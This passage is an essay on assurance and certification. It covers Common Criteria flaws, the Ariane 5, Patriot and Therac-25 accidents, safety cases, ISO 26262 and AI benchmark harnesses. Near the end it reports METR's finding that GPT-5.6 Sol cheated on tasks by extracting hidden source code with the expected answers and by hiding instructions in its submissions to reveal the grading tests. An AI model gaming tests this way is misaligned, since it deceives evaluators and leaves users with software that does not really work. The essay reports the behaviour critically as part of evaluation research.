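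A second flaw in Infineon's software, known as EUCLEAK, became public in September 2024. Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab showed that someone with physical access to a device and suitable laboratory equipment could work out a secret key from the device's electromagnetic emissions. According to Roche, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. Such evaluations are graded from one to five by how hard the evaluators try to break the product, and these were at the top two grades. They were meant to cover skilled attackers with good equipment, so Roche's attack was well within the certified context.

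The best-known affected product was the YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to websites. Its maker, Yubico, rated the problem as moderate because an attacker would need the device, specialist knowledge and expensive equipment. That rating is reasonable for most users, who don't face such attackers, but it is a poor defence of the top certification grades, which buyers pay for to protect against them. Yubico had already replaced Infineon's library in new devices, but owners couldn't update old ones.

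In the 1990s, the NSA's evaluation programme told buyers in NCSC's *The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions* that a rating didn't mean a product was impenetrable, and that it was "even possible that the independent assessment overlooked some failure" to meet the criteria. Certifiers can also repeat evaluations, as the German and Dutch certification bodies require every 18 months for the oldest certificate in a chain of products that build on one another.

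Evaluations of related products aren't independent. Janovsky and colleagues describe how a laboratory can reuse part of one evaluation for another product in the same family, and their 2023 study found that the same laboratory usually carries out a product's later evaluations. Repeated evaluations are therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. If 80 evaluators each had an independent 10% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would be about 0.02%, but related evaluations may all miss the same flaw, just as two versions of a program may fail on the same inputs.

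Sometimes a manufacturer misuses a correctly certified component, and the certificate for its own product is then incorrect. The Athena IDProtect smartcard had a flaw, Minerva, that leaked information about its secret keys through small differences in timing. The card relied on certified cryptographic functions from another company, Atmel. Atmel's Security Target described some functions as secure and others as fast, and stated that the fast ones had no protection against certain kinds of leak. Janovsky and colleagues report that the card's makers had probably used the fast ones by mistake, which would make the card's certificate inaccurate even though Atmel's was accurate.

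### Counting the vulnerabilities

These cases are famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how often certificates fail. For their 2023 study, Janovsky and colleagues built a tool that collects the public documents on every Common Criteria certificate and matches the product names against the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of known security flaws.

The researchers collected 1,631 active certificates and 3,725 archived ones. The tool linked 88 of the active certificates and 274 of the archived ones, about 7% of the total, to at least one published vulnerability. It linked those 362 certificates to a total of 3,114 vulnerabilities. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% were right.

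About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate. The manufacturer may have fixed them by then, but the public documents usually don't show which fixes a certified version included.

The study also tested whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or less serious vulnerabilities. It used a rank correlation, which is −1 if a higher level always goes with a lower value, 0 if there is no consistent relationship and +1 if a higher level always goes with a higher value. Some of the results were:

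| What evaluators graded | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Search for vulnerabilities | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Description of the product's functions | −0.06 | −0.24 |

A product's certification level was almost unrelated to its number of vulnerabilities, but higher levels were associated with lower average severity. Janovsky and colleagues call the relationship with severity strong, although many statisticians would call correlations of this size weak or moderate.

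Even that relationship may have little to do with evaluation. More people examine a popular operating system than an obscure network switch, so they report more flaws in it. A larger share of those flaws may be minor, which would lower the average severity without making the product any safer. Manufacturers may also seek higher levels for simpler products, which might have fewer serious flaws anyway.

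The analysis also leaves out smartcards, because their manufacturers seldom report flaws to the database. The tool found only two distinct vulnerabilities for smartcards, one of them ROCA. Yet smartcards account for 72% of the active certificates at EAL4 or above, according to the 2024 study. The correlations therefore provide very little evidence about the products that evaluators examine most thoroughly.

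The totals also do not separate misapplied certificates from incorrect ones, because the tool counts a flaw anywhere in a product, even in a part that the evaluators excluded. For example, evaluators certified a network camera on the assumption that attackers had "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to its local network. A flaw in how the camera handled network messages would count against it, even though the certificate did not cover attacks from such a device. Janovsky and colleagues think counting flaws this way generally matches what buyers expect, and they mention anecdotal evidence that some manufacturers narrow the scope of evaluation on purpose.

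They also read 25 updates to certificates for products in which somebody had found a vulnerability after certification. One manufacturer took three years to fix three flaws that were already public before certification. Several other manufacturers argued that a flaw lay outside the evaluated part of the product, but gave their reasons only in a confidential report.

### Who pays the evaluator

In 2009, Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria argued that evaluations miss flaws because of economic incentives. The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, and wants a certificate quickly and cheaply, so a laboratory known to be difficult will lose customers to an easier one. The buyer, who suffers if the product fails, has no part in the choice. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson developed this criticism in 2012 and objected to the secrecy of evaluations.

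This explanation fits the PIN entry devices well, since three academics with a small budget found what the paid evaluators had missed or tolerated. It fits the Infineon flaws less well. ROCA was a subtle mathematical weakness and EUCLEAK took a specialist to find, so a well-paid laboratory with no wish to please Infineon might have missed both.

The explanation doesn't fit the Windows NT rating of 1995. NCSC states that the NSA's programme charged manufacturers nothing for evaluations. Its evaluators worked for the NSA or for federally funded research organisations, and the Defense Department was a major buyer. The rating still misled a defence agency because officials there ignored the limits of what the evaluators had examined, and changing who paid for evaluations wouldn't have prevented that.

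Certifiers reply that laboratories don't make the final decision. In the US scheme, a laboratory needs official accreditation, and a government-appointed team supervises each evaluation. For Windows 2000, Microsoft paid the laboratory, but the supervisors joined its meetings, reviewed the test plans and decided disputed points. One reason to let manufacturers pay is that an evaluation can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, more than most individual buyers would spend.

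NIAP's report on Windows 2000 gives some support to both sides. On a strict reading, the profile required two ways of selecting entries from the security log, and Windows had only one. NIAP ruled that one was enough because the profile was meant to offer a choice. The profile also called for tests of the underlying hardware. Microsoft and the laboratory argued that this requirement didn't apply because the hardware was part of the certified product, and NIAP agreed "after considerable discussion". Both rulings may well be right, and NIAP published them. But in the second dispute the laboratory sided with Microsoft, its customer, and NIAP's report relied largely on the laboratory's account of the evaluation.

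Researchers have seldom seen what happens inside an evaluation laboratory. *SoK* (2026), a paper on how Common Criteria evaluations fail, notes that existing studies examine what goes into an evaluation or what comes out. It draws on public documents and its author's experience at an accredited laboratory. That experience is useful, but it comes from one part of the industry and can't show how often laboratories are lenient.

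### No uncertified comparison

To learn whether certification makes products more secure, researchers would have to compare certified products with similar uncertified ones that attackers and researchers had examined just as closely. Janovsky and colleagues come nearest. They compare the kinds of flaw in certified products with those in open-source software and find much the same mix, with memory errors and poor input checking near the top in both. But this comparison doesn't show how common flaws are in either group, because a product with ten flaws and a product with a thousand could have the same proportions of each kind.

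Some certified products have almost no uncertified counterparts to compare them with. Governments generally require certified chips in passports, for example. For other products, researchers could compare a certified version with an uncertified one from the same manufacturer, but the two would differ in age and popularity, which both affect how many flaws people find.

Vulnerability databases also don't record much of the good that evaluators may do. Microsoft says that during the Windows NT 4.0 evaluation, evaluators could request changes to any part of the product, and Microsoft would make them before the evaluation continued. A flaw fixed at that stage would probably never appear in a public database, so nobody can count the attacks that an evaluation prevented.

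## Accidents after a change of use, and the safety case as a reply

Accident investigators can trace a failure back to the decision that caused it and find out what the engineers had assumed, which a count of vulnerabilities can't show. In three well-documented cases, software that had seemed sound for years failed after people put it in a different machine or used the same machine differently.

### Ariane 5

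On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. Its two identical guidance units ran practically the same software as those on Ariane 4, an older rocket that was still flying. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a number that grew too large for the space the software reserved for it.

Before a launch, the guidance units have to determine which way is down and which way is north, which normally takes at least 45 minutes. On Ariane 4, the program that did this kept running briefly after lift-off, so the launch team could restart a countdown stopped in its last seconds without repeating the whole procedure. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

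One of the program's internal results, the "horizontal bias", depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software converted it into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number no longer fitted. The rest took less than three seconds:

1. The backup unit detected the error and shut down its processor, as its specification required.
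2. Less than a tenth of a second later, the active unit did the same, because it ran the same software.
3. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data.
4. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, began to break up and destroyed itself, as its designers intended in such a case.

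The engineers had considered this kind of error and found seven variables that might cause it, but they protected only four, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They left the horizontal bias unprotected because they believed it was physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was true on Ariane 4. The project's partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the units' specification. In Zave and Jackson's notation, S stayed the same while W changed.

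The rule about shutting down the processor relied on another assumption, that errors come from random hardware faults, so a backup will still work. On Ariane 4, that assumption was already wrong for design errors, but no flight had exposed the problem.

A ground test with a simulated Ariane 5 flight path would have revealed the fault. The engineers had planned to include the real units in their full simulations, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted the engineers' technical arguments but saw a "definite risk" in relying on separate tests or previous use of the units.

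The Board blamed errors in the software's specification and design. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, blamed the engineering of the whole system, including how the project had established the new rocket's requirements. In 1997, Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer argued that the software should have carried an assume-guarantee contract stating the largest value it could accept. The Board also wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its limits. Such a declaration would have helped only if somebody had compared it with the new flight path.

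### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A nearby Patriot air defence battery had failed to track it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, explains that engineers originally designed the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. To avoid detection, a battery would operate for only a few hours before moving. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed in one place and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

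The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer had to convert this count into seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, one tenth has infinitely many digits, as one third has in decimals, and the computer could keep only 24 bits. The value it used was too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours, the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the error was

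3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

After first detecting a missile, the radar looked for it again in a small area of sky. The clock error moved this area away from the missile:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search area (metres) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

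After about 20 hours, the missile would be outside the area. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that the error didn't cancel out when the computer subtracted one time from another, because programmers had introduced a more accurate conversion in some parts of the software but not in others.

On 11 February, the Army received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users didn't run their batteries for that long. They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February, but they didn't calculate how long a battery could run safely with the old one. On 21 February, they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day too late. Restarting the system took at most 90 seconds and would have reset the clock.

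GAO's account therefore explains why the battery didn't fire at the Scud, but it doesn't show that a Patriot would have destroyed it. Experts still dispute how many Scuds the Patriots hit in that war.

### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. The standard account, Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), is based on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Leveson and Turner couldn't find out in detail how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had managed and checked its software, and they warn that they may have missed relevant factors.

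On an earlier model, the Therac-20, hardware circuits protected the patient, and the computer only made the machine more convenient to use. AECL reused some of the Therac-20's software in the Therac-25 but didn't duplicate all the hardware protection, so the software now had to prevent overdoses.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, quickly corrected the mistake and started the treatment. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program could miss a correction made in that time. One part of the machine then followed the old setting and another the new one. The display showed a minor fault and too small a dose, so she pressed the key to continue. The doctors had prescribed 180 rads, but according to later simulations the patient may have received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. He died five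 months later, and another patient died after the same thing happened in April. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, reproduced the fault with the operator's help, after practising until he could type fast enough.

Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, then looked for the fault on a Therac-20. He had noticed that his machine blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using it. He found that unusual ways of correcting the settings triggered the same bug that killed two people in Texas. On the Therac-20 the bug only blew fuses because, as Leveson and Turner explain, the machine's circuits stopped the beam from turning on.

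The assumption that no longer held was that hardware would catch dangerous software errors. AECL's 1983 safety analysis made matters worse by leaving out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

This comparison is better evidence than most accidents provide, because both machines had the same bug. It also shows why it is useful to examine software before anyone knows its next use. An evaluator who found the bug in the Therac-20 could have reported it as a defect, even though it had hurt nobody. The Therac-25 also had another bug, which was involved in the last accident, at Yakima in January 1987. A counter returned to zero at every 256th step, and the program then skipped a safety check.

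### Hindsight and selection

The investigators of Ariane 5 knew which assumption had caused the accident, but the engineers had to find it among thousands before the flight. The Board acknowledged that reviewers on such a project deal successfully with "literally thousands of problems" and that design errors of this kind are hard to detect. Besides the variable that caused the failure, two others were unprotected and caused no trouble. If the rocket had reached orbit, hardly anyone would have criticised the decision to leave all three unprotected.

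The excuse that a problem was obvious only in hindsight is weaker where people had warnings. The Army had the Israeli data. AECL told the hospital in Tyler that it knew of no overdoses involving the Therac-25, although it already knew of one in Hamilton, Ontario, and had received a letter from Yakima about a suspected one.

The accidents are also a biased sample of software reuse, as the famous failures were of certified products, because nobody holds an inquiry when reused software works. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, points out in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) that US agencies record every fatal car accident, while hardly any such data exist for software.

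### Can software be safe by itself?

Nancy Leveson, who has investigated software accidents for decades, argues in *The Therac-25* (2017) that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe. A program only sends signals, and whether a signal hurts somebody depends on how the machine and the people who use it respond. On this view, safety belongs to the whole system in its setting, so nobody can determine it by studying the software alone. A program that was safe in one machine may be dangerous in another. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the same principle to AI.

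Leveson also says that nearly all accidents involving software come from wrong requirements, not from programmers' mistakes in coding correct ones. Ariane 5 is an example, since its guidance units shut down exactly as specified. The Therac-25 is an exception, and Leveson and Turner call it unusual because coding errors played a part. Her evidence comes largely from accident reports, so it has the selection problem too.

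Her argument about safety is convincing, but facts about software alone can still be useful. A designer who knows a machine's limit can use a proof that a program never sends a signal above a certain value, even though that proof alone doesn't establish safety.

A committee of the US National Research Council made related recommendations, with Daniel Jackson as its chairman. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) begins from the principle that "no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions". It asks for "the three Es":

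- explicit claims about which properties the system has and under what conditions
- evidence for those claims
- expertise, because the committee didn't think that following a fixed set of methods could replace skilled judgement

The National Research Council also found that testing alone will rarely provide enough evidence for very high dependability, so developers have to add analysis. According to the summary published by the National Academies, which include the Council, software should count as "guilty until proven innocent", and the developer has to convince the certifier. The Ariane inquiry had reached the same view after finding that engineers treated software as correct until someone showed it wasn't.

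### Building a safety case

Developers often present such evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe "for a given application in a given environment". The quoted phrase comes from a British defence standard, which asks for a convincing argument. British regulators extended the method to offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988, and some AI companies have since adopted it.

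Infusion pumps, which push a drug through a tube into a patient's vein, are another example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of problems with them between 2005 and 2009, and later recommended that manufacturers submit a safety case with new models. A real safety case can run to hundreds of pages, but a short invented one is enough to show the steps.

The manufacturer first makes the *claim* that the pump won't give a patient a dangerous overdose. The claim is about the patient because the dose a pump emits may differ from the dose that reaches the patient, as the slides *5 Criteria for Credibility* illustrate. Daniel Jackson makes the same point about radiotherapy, where the aim is to protect the patient, not merely to calculate the beam settings correctly.

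The *context* comes next. The pump is for adults on a hospital ward. Trained nurses set it, a second nurse checks the dose, the hospital's pharmacy supplies the drugs in standard strengths, and someone answers any alarm within two minutes.

The *argument* connects the claim to things that people can check. Suppose that an overdose can happen in three ways. Somebody may enter the wrong dose, the motor may run too fast, or the drug may run through the tube under its own weight after somebody takes the tube out of the pump. If the manufacturer can show that each is unlikely enough, and that there are no other ways, the claim follows. The *evidence* might be:

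| Cause of overdose | Protection | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong dose entered | The software rejects doses above a limit for each drug, and a second nurse checks | A trial in which 40 nurses set the pump |
| Motor runs too fast | A separate sensor stops it | Analysis of the code, and tests with a faulty motor |
| Drug runs freely | A clamp closes when the tube leaves the pump | Mechanical tests of the clamp |

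Finally, the manufacturer and assessors record their *doubts*. For example, the argument overlooked that if the pharmacy sends a bag with ten times the usual strength, the patient will receive ten times the dose, even though the pump runs exactly as the nurse set it. The nurses in the trial also probably weren't at the end of a night shift. For each doubt, the manufacturer can collect more evidence, change the design, or state openly that a risk remains.

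Daniel Jackson says an independent certifier should be able to check a case with much less work than it took to write. The case should also list every assumption it doesn't justify, so that everyone knows who is responsible for each one. On the ward, the hospital would be responsible for making sure a second nurse checks the dose.

### Moving the pump to the patient's home

Now suppose that the hospital sends a patient home with the same pump, and her husband looks after it. The assessors can go through the case line by line:

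| Part of the hospital case | What changes at home | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor stops a fast motor | Perhaps the temperature and power supply | Keep the tests if home conditions are within the tested range |
| Clamp closes the tube | An untrained person handles it | Keep the mechanical tests, add tests of handling |
| Software limits the dose | The drug may come from another pharmacy | Check the limits against the drug and its strength |
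| Second nurse checks the dose | There is no second nurse | Find a replacement, such as a visiting nurse who locks the settings |
| Nurses set the pump correctly in a trial | The husband isn't a nurse | Repeat the trial with patients and relatives |
| Somebody answers alarms within two minutes | He may be asleep or out | Provide new protection and new evidence |

The move also changes the requirement. On the ward, stopping the motor is usually safe because a nurse will soon restart it. At home, the drug may stop for hours, which could be dangerous for some patients. The sensor that prevents one kind of harm may therefore cause another, so the manufacturer needs an additional claim about interruptions, with its own evidence.

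Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) write in *Assured Autonomy* that an assurance argument "is useful only in its intended context". That is too strong for the pump, because the tests of the sensor and the clamp are still useful at home. Topcu and colleagues also recommend stating how sensitive an argument is to changes in its context, which is more helpful because it lets an assessor see which tests to keep.

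### Parts for unknown customers

A company that makes steering sensors can't write a safety case for every car that might use them. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, offers a compromise called a *safety element out of context*. The supplier assumes what a typical car will require from the sensor and what the rest of the car will do. It develops and tests the sensor under these assumptions and gives them to its customers. The carmaker must then check that they hold for the actual car.

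For example, the supplier might assume that a car can tolerate a wrong steering signal for 100 milliseconds, and design a sensor that detects its own faults within 50. That is too slow for a car that can tolerate only 20. The carmaker may be able to change the car's design, perhaps by adding a second sensor, or it can ask the supplier for a sensor that detects faults faster. If the difference between the supplier's assumption and the actual car doesn't affect safety, the carmaker can explain why and use the sensor as it is.

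The name is misleading, because the supplier develops the part for an assumed context. Common Criteria evaluators also take the manufacturer's assumptions as true when certifying a product. But ISO 26262 makes the carmaker responsible for checking the supplier's assumptions, while someone who buys a certified operating system may never read its Security Target.

The compromise depends on the supplier writing down every assumption that matters. Ariane's engineers had agreed that the horizontal bias would stay small, but their reasoning was so deep in the project's documents that outside reviewers were unlikely to find it. *Safety of Software Intensive Systems from First Principles*, a white paper from Codethink, a software company with its own approach to promote, calls the method "fundamentally inapplicable" to systems with complex software. That objection is reasonable for a whole operating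 system, which affects other programs in so many ways that no list of assumptions is likely to be complete, but it is less convincing for a steering sensor with one output.

### Integrity levels

An *integrity level* indicates how rigorously engineers must work to prevent a dangerous failure. ISO 26262 has four, from A to D. For each hazard, engineers rate three things: how badly it could injure people (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for people to avoid that harm (1 to 3). In effect, they add up the ratings. A total of 10 requires level D, 9 requires C, 8 requires B and 7 requires A. Below 7, ordinary quality control is enough.

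If the steering suddenly pulls to one side on a motorway, the total may be 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which requires level D. In a shuttle that never goes faster than walking pace, the same fault may get 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 and need no level. The level depends on what could happen in a particular use, much as the Orange Book's risk index depended on a site's data and users. A supplier that advertises a "level D" sensor means that its engineers worked to that level against the requirements they assumed.

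Leveson objects that most safety standards concentrate on whether software does what its requirements say, which wouldn't have saved Ariane 5.

### Proven in use

A supplier may want to rely on an older part's service record instead of developing the part again. ISO 26262 allows this as a "proven in use" argument. For level D, the target is 1.2 billion hours of service without a relevant incident. By the same reasoning as for failure-free tests, a clean record of that length gives about 70% confidence that the true rate is below one incident per billion hours. A million cars driven for 400 hours a year would accumulate those hours in three years.

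Unlike an integrity level, which describes how a part was developed, a service record describes how the part behaved, so it can reveal mistakes the developers didn't think of. But it can do this only for conditions the part has met, so ISO 26262 requires the old and new uses to be the same or very similar, and the supplier must analyse any changes. Years of successful Ariane 4 flights wouldn't have met this requirement for Ariane 5.

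The supplier must also hear about the incidents. Daniel Jackson cites an estimate that users report perhaps one medical device failure in 40. If carmakers heard of only one incident in 40, a record of 1.2 billion hours without a reported incident would support a limit on the incident rate that is 40 times higher, or one incident per 25 million hours. A clean record can also be far too short. *The Therac-25 Incidents* notes that the machine's software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that this record led AECL to assume it was safe.

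### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent review for the government, concluded in his 2009 report that escaped fuel had most probably reached a hot-air pipe.

BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that a competent one would have revealed the danger. Many involved believed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. When BAE Systems handed over its work, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

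The 30 years were also a poor proven-in-use argument. The Nimrod entered service in 1969 without air-to-air refuelling equipment, which the air force added in 1982 for the Falklands War. Its record before then was therefore no evidence of whether such refuelling might cause fires.

People can state the use and the environment and still produce a bad safety case, because anyone who is sure of the conclusion will tend to look for evidence that supports it. Leveson has made the same criticism of safety cases in general. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but recommended making them shorter and having people who know the system write them. He also suggested calling them "risk cases" so that the writers would start by looking for danger.

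### The argument for fixed rules

The main alternative to a safety case is a prescriptive standard, which tells engineers what to do. An inspector can check that they did it without judging a long argument. This matters when developers lack experience. An FDA official quoted by Leveson and Turner said that much life-critical software came from small firms that knew little about safety engineering. A rule that every radiation machine must have independent hardware protection would probably have prevented the deaths in Tyler, whatever AECL believed about its software.

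Leveson's best example is the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE. It accepts only evidence verifiable by observation, measurement or testing, and doesn't allow estimates of the probability of future accidents. Before the programme began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine about every three years. By 2017, it had lost none that met the programme's requirements. The Scorpion, which sank in 1968, had not met them. Submarines and their crews also changed in many other ways during those years, so we can't tell from this impressive record how much of the improvement came from the rules about evidence.

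Fixed rules can also waste effort. Daniel Jackson complains that certification standards impose the same, often outdated techniques on every project. Standards for aircraft software, for example, required a very expensive kind of test coverage whose benefits nobody had yet substantiated. He also reports that Microsoft considered its Common Criteria certification more expensive and much less effective than its own security measures. Leveson partly agrees with him, since she doesn't want standards to name specific techniques that may take a decade to update.

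Fixed rules contain assumptions too. Ariane's guidance units followed a rule to shut down after an error, which would have been sensible if a random hardware fault had caused the error. Regulators can require certain protections everywhere and a safety case for whatever the rules don't cover.

### Assurance 2.0

In 2020, the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter kind of safety case called Assurance 2.0. They wanted to make it harder for authors to overlook gaps or collect only favourable evidence.

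One of their principles is that each step of the argument should be deductive wherever possible, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger claim must be true. In the pump example, the manufacturer has to show that three causes of overdose are unlikely and also claim, with evidence, that there are no other causes. A reviewer who thinks of the bag with the wrong strength then knows to challenge the claim that there are no other causes.

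Bloomfield and Rushby call such a reason for doubt a *defeater*. Authors and reviewers should search for defeaters and record how they answered them, so that later assessors don't have to start again. The aim is an argument so well supported that no credible new information would overturn it. Few real arguments will be that strong, so authors also have to record the remaining doubts and explain why they are acceptable.

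They also want authors to ask how well a piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. One way to measure this is

weight of evidence = log [P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false)]

Suppose that a pump with a clear display has a 99% chance of passing the trial with nurses, and one with a confusing display has a 90% chance. The clear display is only 1.1 times as likely to pass, so a pass is weak evidence that a display is clear. A manufacturer that only wants a pass would still choose this trial over a harder one with tired nurses and frequent interruptions. The harder trial might pass 95% of clear displays but only 10% of confusing ones, which would make a clear display 9.5 times as likely to pass.

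The probabilities in such a calculation are often guesses, and a manufacturer can still invent weak objections that are easy to answer, so independent reviewers remain important. With Assurance 2.0, the Nimrod's reviewers would have had better questions to ask, but they would still have needed the time and authority to insist on answers.

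## AI models tested and used in different settings

Researchers can give the same AI model the same task hundreds of times, change one thing in its setting and compare the results. Nobody could run a similar test on the first Ariane 5 by launching it again with one assumption corrected to see whether it would reach orbit.

Most of these experiments use *language models*, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. A language model needs a *harness*, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. A test score therefore measures a model together with a particular harness, and a company that builds the model into its own product will usually write a different harness.

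### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many moves a model needs compared with people.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for OpenAI's leading model with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much working out the model does before it acts:

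| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses differ by 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort, so adding a fixed correction to one column would not give the other. Reasoning effort greatly affects scores with the Standard harness, where low effort oddly does worse than none, but it hardly affects them with the other harness. An evaluator who had tested effort with only one harness would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

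OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff were puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of a game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

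OpenAI recommends comparing models with these settings on, because its own products use them. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its argument is sound for people who use those products. The argument is weaker for a company that builds its own product with the settings off, since the Standard harness may be closer to what that company's customers get.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores and treats them as measures of different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. The Common Criteria countries reached a similar solution with Protection Profiles, since a fixed and stated context lets buyers compare products even if it matches nobody's actual use.

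Comparing two models' scores is misleading when the scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only the lower score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it made the same mistake. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Astra is also far ahead when both models keep their reasoning, although OpenAI tested the older model on a different set of games. Astra therefore seems to do better under either harness, which may be what matters to a buyer choosing between the two.

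### One set of runs, three results

Changing the requirement can alter a result just as much, even if nobody runs the model again. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid instructions in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark it.

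METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a model this capable, so it isn't a neutral compromise.

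A customer who wants working software would agree with METR's usual rule, because a program that only fools the tests is useless. Someone worried about AI models breaking into computers might learn more from the cheating than from the honest attempts. But neither can take 270 hours as the length of task the model can really do, since extracting an answer may be much quicker than finding one. METR also thinks the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

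An evaluator can sometimes rule something out without a reliable number. METR did this when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test results that OpenAI had shared.

### Exam answers and patients' messages

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises people on how urgently they need medical care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* soon made the news by reporting that ChatGPT Health had recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. The figure came from 64 answers to four medical cases, each in 16 versions. The model had to reply with one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and was not allowed to ask questions.

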